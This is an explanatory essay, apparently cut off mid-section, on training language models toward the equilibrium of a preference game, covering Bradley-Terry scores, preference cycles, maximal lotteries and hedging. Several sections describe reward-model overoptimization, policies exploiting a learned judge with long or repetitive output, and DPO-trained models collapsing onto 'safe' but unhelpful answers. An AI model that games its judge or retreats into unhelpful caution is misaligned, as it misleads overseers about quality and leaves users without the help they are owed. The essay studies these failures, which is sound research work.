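# What training a language model toward the equilibrium of a preference game rewards: randomizing, exploiting the judge, and hedging

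## Preference games and the scores they replace

A large language model first learns to predict text and is then trained further to give responses that people want. Much of this later training relies on comparisons, in which a person, or another model standing in for a person, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scalar reward model to these choices, which scores each response on its own. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

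Since 2023 researchers have worked on an alternative that does not use the score. It treats the comparisons as payoffs in a game between two policies. A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. Training aims for an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy.

Part of the reason for replacing scores with preference games is practical. A score fitted to limited data contains errors, and long training against it makes responses that benefit from those errors more common. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which gave the approach its name, lists the potential to avoid this failure among the advantages of optimizing preferences directly. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues,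 2024) studies the same game but warns that solving it on a preference model learned from a fixed dataset typically leads to severe overoptimization too. Deciding between these views requires knowing what the equilibrium objective rewards.

### From comparisons to a score

The raw data are prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one the labeler chose. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it. Most pairs are less one-sided, and labelers disagree about them, so each label behaves like the toss of a weighted coin. The goal is to learn the weight, P(y ≻ y' | x), which is the probability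 that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to y' given prompt x.

The Bradley-Terry formula computes that probability from two scores:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula follows if each labeler perceives every response's score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the larger total. Developers fit r by making the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities.

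The policy π then trains to maximize its average score minus a KL penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − τ·KL(π‖μ).

The reference policy μ is the model before preference training. KL(π‖μ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and it grows as the trained policy moves away from μ. The number τ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

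π(y|x) = μ(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With a small τ nearly all the probability ends up on the top-scoring responses.

A preference model doesn't use r. It reads the prompt and both responses together and returns the probability that people prefer the first. Developers fit it to the same choices by the same principle, and the only structural requirement is that swapping the two responses turns a probability p into 1 − p. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of judge from the same base models on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, a public test of such judges. On reasoning questions, the preference model scored 80.7% against the reward model's 74.2% with the smaller base model, and 94.8% against 87.8% with the larger. In the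 other categories, the two kinds scored within two points of each other. These included the harder chat comparisons, where the smaller preference model picked the right response only 40.5% of the time, which is below chance. The extra flexibility therefore improves some judgments but leaves many errors that training can exploit.

### A majority that no score can represent

The flexibility matters most when majorities run in a circle. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three people and three responses, here called A, B and C. Each person has a perfectly consistent ranking:

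| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which makes a preference cycle. A score that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Formulas like Bradley-Terry give each option a score, so they can represent only transitive preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as their decisive disadvantage.

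Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted score reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the training data. If A, B and C appear equally often, each wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score and the formula predicts 50% for pairs that split two to one. Now suppose people's preferences stay the same but B appears twice as often as each of the others. A's average win rate rises to 54%, because A is compared with B more often, and C's falls to 46%. The fitted score now ranks A first and C last, although two thirds of people prefer C to A.

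An ideal preference model avoids this problem because it records each pair separately. According to the same paper, a model trained on finite data avoids it only partly, because its estimate for a pair still depends on how much data there is near that pair.

### The game and its equilibrium

Once the score is gone, "maximize it" is no longer available as a goal. A response can have a high win rate against one set of rivals and a low one against another. The preference game deals with this by letting an opponent choose the rivals. Write P(π ≻ π') for the probability that a response from π beats a response from π', averaged over prompts. The objective is

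max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

One player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π'). The other picks π' and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'), so the payoffs sum to one.

An equilibrium exists because the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities and any mixture of two policies is itself a policy. Under those conditions, von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the game has the same value v whichever player commits first. If the first player gets v, the second gets 1 − v. The game is symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and win in the same way, so v = 1 − v and the value is one half.

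In the cycle above, a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons against a rival that always answers C. A policy that answers A, B and C with probability one third each wins exactly half against anything, and that is the equilibrium. It is a mixed policy, meaning one that gives positive probability to two or more different responses to the same prompt. (With a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each other response, always giving that response is an equilibrium too.)

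An equilibrium policy is guaranteed to win at least 50% of the time against any possible rival. A policy that beats every existing model 80% of the time is therefore not an equilibrium policy if some rival that nobody has built would beat it 55% of the time. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures distance from equilibrium with the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any rival can get against π minus the lowest win rate π can be held to. Always answering A has a gap of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the even mixture has a gap of zero.

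In practice both players also pay a KL penalty, which makes the payoff P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π‖μ) + τ·KL(π'‖μ). Ye and colleagues give the main reason: a learned preference model is accurate only near the responses it has seen, and those mostly come from something like the reference policy. The regularized equilibrium, the equilibrium of this penalized game, is unique, and its value is still one half. For a given prompt it satisfies

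π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

Here π*(y) is the probability that the equilibrium policy gives to response y, μ(y) is the reference policy's probability for it, and P(y ≻ π*) is the rate at which y beats responses drawn from π*. The sign ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". The formula comes from holding the opponent at π*, which gives every response a fixed win rate. Maximizing the average win rate minus a KL penalty is then the scalar problem from before, with win rates in place of scores. At equilibrium the solution must be π* again, which is why π* appears on both sides. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) write the same condition in terms of log-probabilities in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* and call it by its name in economics, the quantal response equilibrium.

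The formula keeps the policy random even where preferences give no reason to randomize. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each 50%, and 80% of people prefer the first. At equilibrium the first response is exp(0.3/τ) times as likely as the second, so it gets 95% at τ = 0.1 and only 57% at τ = 1. Without the penalty it would get 100%. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) notes in a proof that, in general, the regularized equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy.

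The other feature is that win rates cannot exceed one, so once a response wins most comparisons, a higher score adds little. This can change which policy is best even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues take three responses with scores 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and suppose that the policy must give the first response twice the probability of the second (a strong KL penalty can have nearly this effect). Mixing the first two in that ratio earns an average score of 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third, so score maximization picks the mixture. But the third response beats the mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99, so it has the higher win rate. The second response's high score raises the mixture's average score a lot but its win rate only a little.

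### What one training step pays for

No training run solves the fixed point directly. The policy writes a response y, some opponent policy writes a response y', and the preference model compares them. The update then raises or lowers the probability of y in proportion to

P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ·log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)).

Each response receives one number, as in scalar training. Averaged over the opponent's responses, this number is the win rate against the current opponent, minus a constant and the KL term. Methods differ in their choice of opponent, which can be a fixed policy, the model itself, or, in Nash-MD, a blend of the model and the reference policy. Cai and colleagues note that training against a fixed opponent gives no protection against stronger ones, because the policy only learns to beat that opponent.

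So the incentive at a given step can differ from the incentive at equilibrium. In the same cycle without the penalty, if the opponent answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, C wins 54% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 46%. The step therefore rewards more C, and the best reply to this opponent is to answer C every time. If training goes far in that direction, C becomes common and training starts to reward B, and later A. Training never rewards randomness itself. At the even mixture, every response wins exactly half its comparisons, so the signal is zero on average.

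Whether training reaches the equilibrium depends on the algorithm. Munos and colleagues observe that common methods can circle the equilibrium, and that only the average of all the policies along the way converges to it. Developers release one policy, usually the last, so they may learn little about that model from a proof about the average. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the goal as shrinking a duality gap against opponents that adapt, which is much harder than maximizing a fixed reward.

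If the preference model overrates some kind of response against the current opponent, the update makes that kind more frequent, as it would with a faulty score.

### Overoptimization with scalar reward models

The damage done by a faulty score was hard to measure at first, because measuring it takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

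The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. This is overoptimization: further training raises the score under the learned judge while quality under a better judge stalls or drops. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and R(d) = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

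Best-of-n means drawing n responses and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and data. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, which puts the peak at a larger d. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held at n = 60,000.

Two side results bear on preference games. Raising the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy and acted like stopping early, though the team cautions that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so different methods at the same KL may have optimized by different amounts.

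Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula implicitly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also describes how win rates judged by GPT-4 rise and fall for DPO and its relatives. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on updated feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each round.

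Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation. When data are the limit, increasing the comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million adds only about 9% to the gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes the square root as a general law and proves an exact expression for the best gain, τ times a symmetric version of the KL divergence. But this expression also reduces to a square root of K if scores under the reference policy follow a bell curve, as Aouad and colleagues assume.

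A gold reward model gives each response a scalar score, so its preferences can never form a cycle. These experiments show what happens when a policy optimizes an imperfect score, but they cannot show whether a game played on imperfect preferences gives better results.

### Randomizing, exploiting, hedging

Training toward an equilibrium could push a policy in three directions, and each would leave different traces.

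The trained policy could randomize. Varied output alone is weak evidence of this, because the KL penalty keeps a policy random anyway, as the two-response example showed. Better evidence would be a policy that settles on one response when there is a Condorcet winner, but mixes responses when preferences form a cycle and keeps mixing them as τ shrinks.

The model could learn an exploit, a kind of response that the learned judge rates above its true quality. A second, better judge can reveal this if the model's win rate rises under the training judge but stalls or falls under the better one. It also helps to identify the exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated outputs as typical, and stresses that a judge can fit its labels well and still fail on the responses that optimization favors.

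The model could also hedge, giving up some expected success to avoid losing badly, either by mixing responses or by choosing one safe response. It would then win less often against ordinary rivals but more often against the hardest one. Hedging against rivals is different from hedging against disagreement among people. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a response half the population loves and half detests can have the same expected win rate as one everybody finds acceptable, so the standard game does not distinguish them. Bland output is ambiguous evidence of hedging. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes DPO-trained models that, when pushed far from the reference policy, collapse onto a narrow set of "safe" but unhelpful responses. The survey classes this as overoptimization, although it looks like caution.

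## When the exact equilibrium randomizes

To isolate the effect of the preferences, suppose developers know P(y ≻ y' | x) exactly for every pair of responses and make τ so small that the KL penalty has no effect. Then, for a single prompt, whether the equilibrium policy randomizes depends only on whether a Condorcet winner exists.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) assume that no pair of responses splits people exactly in half. They prove that the equilibrium policy gives the same response every time if there is a Condorcet winner, and mixes responses if there is none.

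If w is a Condorcet winner, a rival that always answers w wins half the time when the policy also answers w, and more than half the time when the policy answers anything else. So any policy that sometimes gives a different answer loses to that rival more than half the time overall. Conversely, if always answering y is an equilibrium, no response beats y. If there are no ties, y must then beat every other response, so y is the Condorcet winner.

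A mixed equilibrium needs at least three responses. If it used only two, one of them, say u, would beat the other. A rival that always answered u would win half the time against u and more than half the time against the other response, so the mixture could not be an equilibrium.

A preference cycle alone does not make the equilibrium policy randomize. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 51% prefer y1 to y2, 51% prefer y2 to y3, and 54% prefer y3 to y1, but a fourth response is preferred to these three by 53%, 52% and 51%, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth response. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, the response with the highest score is the Condorcet winner, so without a penalty the preference game and score maximization produce the same policy.

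### How rare a Condorcet winner is

Liu and colleagues also estimate how often a winner exists. In their setup, m labelers each rank n responses, and one response beats another if most labelers rank it higher. In the simplest model, each labeler draws one of the n! possible rankings with equal probability. The more flexible Luce model gives each response a positive weight. Each labeler fills the ranking from the top, choosing the next response from those left with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive numbers as n grows.

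Under either assumption, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labelers this is 1/√n, with five it is n^(−2/3), and with any even number it is 1/n.

The three-labeler case shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose y is in the top fraction u of every labeler's ranking. Two given labelers both rank a given other response above y with probability about u², so about n·u² responses beat y with those two votes. For y to remain unbeaten, this number must be around one or less, so u can be at most about 1/√n. All three labelers rank y that high with probability about n^(−3/2). Since there are n responses, the probability that one of them is unbeaten is about n·n^(−3/2) = 1/√n.

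With few responses, one often beats all the others. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, only about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. But a language model can write an enormous number of responses to a prompt, so they conclude that the equilibrium will almost always be mixed.

That conclusion depends heavily on the small, fixed number of labelers. In the Luce model, a random person prefers a response with weight λ to one with weight λ' with probability λ/(λ + λ'). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores log λ and log λ'. In the population as a whole, the response with the largest weight therefore beats every other response, and there are no cycles. (If all the weights are equal, every pair ties and every policy is an equilibrium.)

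The Condorcet winner disappears only because a small panel is a noisy sample. Suppose y has weight 2 and each rival has weight 1, so two thirds of people prefer y to any given rival. A panel of three sides with that rival 26% of the time, so with thousands of rivals, some will beat y by chance. A panel of 101 makes this mistake less than 0.1% of the time. But the payoff in the preference game is meant to reflect the whole population, where the Luce model with unequal weights predicts a Condorcet winner and therefore no mixing. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the number of labelers grows along with the number of responses.

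The assumptions about rankings are also doubtful for text. A Luce ranking puts two rewordings of the same answer in unrelated places, while a real reader would put them side by side. Because the weights are bounded, even the worst response beats the best one in some fixed fraction of comparisons, which is hard to believe when the worst response is gibberish. People's tastes also often have a common structure. If labelers differ only in how long a response they like, and each prefers responses closer to their own ideal length, a response of the median ideal length beats all responses of other lengths. Duncan Black proved this kind of result for committees in 1948, and it holds for any number of options.

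Part of the result holds under weaker assumptions. Liu and colleagues show that the conclusion doesn't change if a minority of the labelers have arbitrary rankings, as long as the rest follow the Luce model. They also cite a documented case of cyclic majorities in a large electorate, so cycles do occur in practice. But neither the theorem nor this case is an estimate of how many real prompts lack a Condorcet winner.

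### The weights in a three-response cycle

To find how much probability each response gets when there is a cycle and no winner, suppose y1 beats y2 with probability 1/2 + a, y2 beats y3 with probability 1/2 + b, and y3 beats y1 with probability 1/2 + c, where the margins a, b and c are all positive. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the equilibrium probabilities of y1, y2 and y3.

No response can win more than half the time against the equilibrium policy, or a rival would use it. The policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so every response that it uses must win exactly half. For the three responses this means

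a·p2 = c·p3,  b·p3 = a·p1,  c·p1 = b·p2.

The first equation, for example, balances what y1 gains against y2 with what it loses against y3. The solution is

p1 : p2 : p3 = b : c : a.

So each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For y1, this is b, the margin between y2 and y3.

This can separate weight from popularity completely. Suppose 80% prefer y1 to y2, 55% prefer y2 to y3, and 55% prefer y3 to y1:

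| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| y2 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| y3 | 50% | 75% |

The most popular response gets the same probability as the least popular one. If y1 beat y2 by even more, y1 would get less probability, because y2 would then reach a win rate of one half only if it faced y3, which it can beat, more often. A scalar reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would give y1 the highest score, and maximizing that score would always select y1.

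The equilibrium depends only on the ratios between the margins. Majorities of 53%, 50.5% and 50.5% would give the same equilibrium as in the table, even though people would be almost indifferent. A strongly mixed equilibrium is therefore not evidence of strong disagreement.

### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues use a different cycle to argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of a population better than score maximization does. Their population has three types of people, and each type cares about only one pair of responses and chooses at random on the other pairs. Type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

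If a share s of the population decides a pair and everyone else splits evenly, the preferred response wins with probability 1/2 + s/2, so each pair's margin is proportional to the share of the type that decides it. By the rule above, y1 gets the share of type 3, the type that compares y2 with y3. Similarly, y2 gets the share of type 2, and y3 gets the share of type 1. The equilibrium probabilities are therefore 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε, which match the values Munos and colleagues report.

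With the scalar method, by contrast, y1 has the highest fitted score for any ε above zero, so the score-maximizing policy always gives y1. For any ε below zero, it always gives y2. A tiny change in the population that moves ε across zero therefore replaces one response with the other, while the equilibrium probabilities change smoothly.

The example supports the paper's point about stability near ε = 0, but it is weaker evidence about whether the equilibrium represents people. The equilibrium gives each response a probability equal to the population share of the type that has no opinion about it. This is hard to notice near ε = 0 because all the shares are close to one third. If type 1 shrinks to 2% of the population and the other two types make up 49% each, the equilibrium gives y2 a probability of 49%, even though only 2% of people prefer y2 to any other response and 49% prefer y3 to y2.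 The policy uses y2 because y2 narrowly beats y1.

Score maximization jumps when two responses swap places at the top of the ranking. The equilibrium can jump too, if a narrow majority changes sides and breaks the cycle. Suppose a and b are 0.1 and 51% prefer y3 to y1, so that c is 0.01. Then y1 and y3 each get about 48% of the probability and y2 gets about 5%. If the 51% falls to 49%, y1 beats both of the others and gets 100%. An error in a learned preference model could cause the same jump.

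### Maximal lotteries and majority rule

Voting theorists studied this equilibrium, which they call a maximal lottery, decades before anyone applied it to language models. In their terms, the responses are candidates and a policy is a lottery that picks the winner at random. A lottery is maximal if, when one candidate is drawn from it and one from any other lottery, at least as many voters are expected to prefer the first candidate as the second. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

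In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that the equilibrium of the unpenalized preference game is a maximal lottery. The expected vote margin per voter is 2P − 1, where P is the win rate, so the policy that maximizes the worst margin also maximizes the worst win rate. An indifferent voter counts as half a vote for each side. Forced choices reproduce this split if indifferent labelers pick at random, but not if they tend to pick the response they see first.

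Because of this connection, results from voting theory apply here. Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic rule for ranking three or more options can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid giving one person all the power. Maura-Rivero and colleagues rely on a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, who showed that versions of these conditions can all hold if the outcome can be a lottery. Under their assumptions about how people compare lotteries, maximal lotteries are the only way to satisfy them.

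Suppose five people rank three colors. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all pairwise contests, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so a fitted score ranks red highest. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two and scores higher, so adding an option that nobody ranks first changes the winner. The equilibrium policy always answers blue, with or without green, because blue is the Condorcet winner.

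This is majority rule, and it gives nothing to the minority. Two people in five rank blue last and get it every time, while nobody ranks red last. Distortion bounds measure how much average satisfaction a rule can lose in this way. A rule called random dictatorship picks one person at random and uses that person's favorite, so the answer would be red 40% of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model before preference training resembles a random dictatorship that weights people in proportion to how much text they wrote. If they are right, training toward the exact equilibrium can remove the rough proportional representation that the reference policy had.

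### The Smith set and reworded responses

If there is no Condorcet winner, a weaker guarantee still applies. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. With a Condorcet winner the group has one member. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium policy never gives a response from outside the Smith set. If it did, a rival could copy the policy's probabilities inside the set, rescaled to add up to one. The rival would break even when the policy answered from inside the set and win more than half the time when it did not. (If the policy never answered from inside the set, any member of the set would beat it.)

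Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the idea with a request to summarize the French Revolution. There may be no summary that beats all others, but there could be a core of good summaries that each beat every summary outside it. An equilibrium policy would produce only summaries from this core.

The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the size of the Smith set. Liu and colleagues conjecture that in their model, with a fixed number of labelers, the probability that the Smith set contains every response approaches one as the number of responses grows. They see this as a chance to preserve preferences for all responses, but it would also mean that the guarantee doesn't exclude any response.

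A response can also belong to the Smith set and get zero probability in the equilibrium. In another of their examples, y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle, and a fourth response beats y1 but loses to y2 and y3, with every comparison decided by a two-thirds majority. All four belong to the Smith set. The equilibrium gives the first three responses one third each and the fourth nothing, because the fourth wins only 4/9 of its comparisons against that mixture.

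Language models also produce many responses that differ only in wording. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows how such near-copies distort Elo ratings, which rest on the same kind of formula as Bradley-Terry scores. The contestants in the paper are AI agents instead of responses, but the mathematics is the same. For example, suppose agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the ratings predict that A beats C only 63% of the time.

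Maximal lotteries do not have this problem because they satisfy composition consistency, which means that a group of copies gets the same total probability as the original would alone. If someone adds ten rewordings of y1 to the cycle in the table above, the rewordings and the original share y1's 12.5%.

How the wordings divide the group's probability depends on which of them people prefer. If 51% of people prefer one wording to each of the others, it gets the whole 12.5%. If people are indifferent, any division is an equilibrium. So the exact game never rewards variety of wording for its own sake. The guarantee holds only if all versions do equally well against every response outside the group, and real rewordings meet that condition approximately at best.

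### Changing the payoff

One might hope to get a more representative mixture by paying the players something other than the raw win probability. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the payoff P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for a function Ψ of the developer's choice. They work out which functions preserve the properties above, again assuming no ties. If Ψ is continuous, the conditions are:

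| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Also mixes if there is none | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Never leaves the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |

The square root of t meets only the first condition, so a game with that payoff can have a single response as its equilibrium even when another response beats it. The square of t meets the first two. The probability t itself and the log-odds log(t/(1 − t)) both meet all three. When the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the log-odds equals the difference in scores. The equality in the last row also requires that swapping two responses turns a probability p into 1 − p. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use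 do not enforce this, and that training on them may lead outside the Smith set.

Shi and colleagues interpret the breadth of these conditions as robustness, and that seems right for which responses are eligible. But the same opinions can produce quite different weights, depending on a technical choice about the payoff. In the cycle with majorities of 80%, 55% and 55%, the raw probability gives y3 a weight of 75%, and the log-odds payoff gives it 78%. A payoff that records only which response has the majority gives all three responses one third. They prove that the equilibrium under this payoff also stays inside the Smith set, although the payoff is not continuous.

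### Why the equilibrium cannot match opinion

A natural standard for representing opinion is preference matching. If 51% of people prefer y1 to y2 and these are the only responses, the model should answer y1 51% of the time. For more responses, Shi and colleagues assume that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with reward r and define the target as q(y) = exp(r(y))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Under this target, the model produces any two responses in the same proportion as people choose between them.

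The ordinary preference game fails this test. Under Bradley-Terry there is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium puts 100% probability on that response, even if it wins only 51% of comparisons. Every payoff that meets the first condition in the table gives the same result. Shi and colleagues prove that no other smooth payoff passes the test either.

In their proof, the payoff for response i against response j may depend only on the ratio of their target probabilities, which is all that a comparison reveals. Call it f(q_i/q_j), and let a response earn a constant C against itself. Neither f nor C may depend on the number of responses n or on the particular target. If q is the only equilibrium and gives every response some probability, it must earn the same payoff against each opposing response j:

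C·q_j + Σ q_i·f(q_i/q_j) = constant, where the sum runs over all i other than j.

This must hold for every possible target. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another and comparing the equations before and after shows that f(x) + x·f'(x) cannot vary with x. Hence f(x) = k/x + c for some constants k and c. Substituting this into the left-hand side gives

c + (C + (n − 1)k − c)·q_j.

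This is the same for all j only if the bracket is zero, so c = C + (n − 1)k. But then f depends on the number of responses, which the setup does not allow. The only exception is k = 0, when every comparison gives the same payoff and every policy is an equilibrium.

A payoff that depends on n can match the target, but for a language model n is extremely large and unknown. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could work, and whether a penalty could help.

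A penalty does help in simple cases. The scalar method produces exactly the target when τ = 1 and the reference policy is even, meaning that it gives every response equal probability. In the preference game with two responses and an even reference policy, τ = 1/4 comes close for moderate majorities. A response preferred by 60% of people gets a probability of 60%, and one preferred by 80% gets 77%, but one preferred by 95% gets only 86%. In this game, though, it is the penalty that keeps the minority's response from disappearing, and the penalty needs an even reference policy, which no language model provides.

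The exact game rewards a policy for being hard to beat. When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy must randomize among several responses to achieve this. A minority view gets probability if it helps balance the cycle, but none if a single response beats every other, however large the minority is. The cases above therefore support a narrower claim than that of Liu and colleagues, who describe mixed equilibria as preserving minority preferences.

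### Telling cycles from the reference policy

With a penalty, mixing caused by a cycle can look just like spread left over from the reference policy. Take three responses to which the reference policy gives 80%, 10% and 10%. For one prompt, two-thirds majorities prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1. For a second prompt everything is the same except that two thirds prefer y3 to y2, which makes y3 the Condorcet winner. Solving the formula for the regularized equilibrium gives these probabilities for y1, y2 and y3:

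| τ | Cycle | Condorcet winner y3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 9%, 11% | 80%, 9%, 12% |
| 0.1 | 63%, 7%, 30% | 60%, 3%, 38% |
| 0.01 | 34%, 29%, 37% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

At τ = 1 both policies nearly match the reference policy. At τ = 0.1 they still resemble each other, although the equilibrium without a penalty would be an even mixture for the first prompt and a single response for the second. The difference becomes obvious only at τ = 0.01. Changing the reference policy also helps tell them apart, because at a very small τ the mixture caused by the cycle stays nearly the same as long as the new reference policy gives all three responses a reasonable probability.

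Liu and colleagues justify ignoring the penalty by noting that τ is typically small. How small it has to be depends on the reference policy, and for long responses it may have to be very small, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a long response A is e^20 times as likely as another response B under the reference policy, and B's win rate against the current policy is 1/6 higher than A's. The trained policy produces B more often than A only if τ is below 1/120. At any larger τ, it still produces A more often, even if a clear majority prefers B.

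## Hedging when preferences are known

A policy can hedge against its rivals by mixing responses or by always giving one safe response. Mixing can lower its win rate against some opponents. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 80%, 55% and 55%, always answering y1, the most popular response, wins 58% of comparisons against an opponent that gives each response a third of the time, while the equilibrium mixture wins 50%. But no rival can push the mixture below 50%, while a rival that always answers y3 holds y1 to 45%. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the equilibrium objective intrinsically more pessimistic than reward maximization and questions whether such pessimism always suits the fine-tuning of generative models.

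If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy hedges by always giving that response, which need not be a moderate one.

### A compromise and a polarizing answer

Suppose someone asks whether their city should cap rents, and the possible answers are a case for the cap, a case against it and a balanced answer. 49% of people rank the case for the cap first, the balanced answer second and the case against it last. Another 49% rank them in the reverse order, and the remaining 2% rank the balanced answer first. The balanced answer then beats each of the others by 51% to 49%, so the equilibrium policy always gives it, even though only 2% of people rank it first.

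If those 2% join the supporters of the cap, the case for the cap beats both other answers by 51 to 49 and gets probability one, even though 49% of people rank it last and nobody ranks the balanced answer last. The objective rewards never losing a majority vote, so a shift of 2% of people is enough to change the result from a compromise to a polarizing answer.

Adding an answer to the data changes what reward maximization favors here. If the data include a careless version of the balanced answer, which everyone ranks just below the original, the balanced answer in the second population wins 67% of its comparisons with the other three. The case for the cap wins 51%, so the balanced answer gets the highest fitted score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general tendency. Because fitted scores rank responses by average win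 rate, they favor broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones. The classic complaint about such rules is that they reward blandness. The equilibrium policy still gives the case for the cap. Against an opponent that gives all four answers equally often, it wins 51% of comparisons, while the balanced answer would win 62.5%. The policy's only gain is a worst-case win rate of 50% instead of 49%.

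### Average utility as a yardstick

Majorities do not record how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this costs the average user. In their model each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and compares responses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

P(user prefers y to y') = σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))).

The number β, called the temperature in the paper, sets how reliably users choose the response with higher utility. At β = 5, a user picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but over one of utility 0.9 in only 62%.

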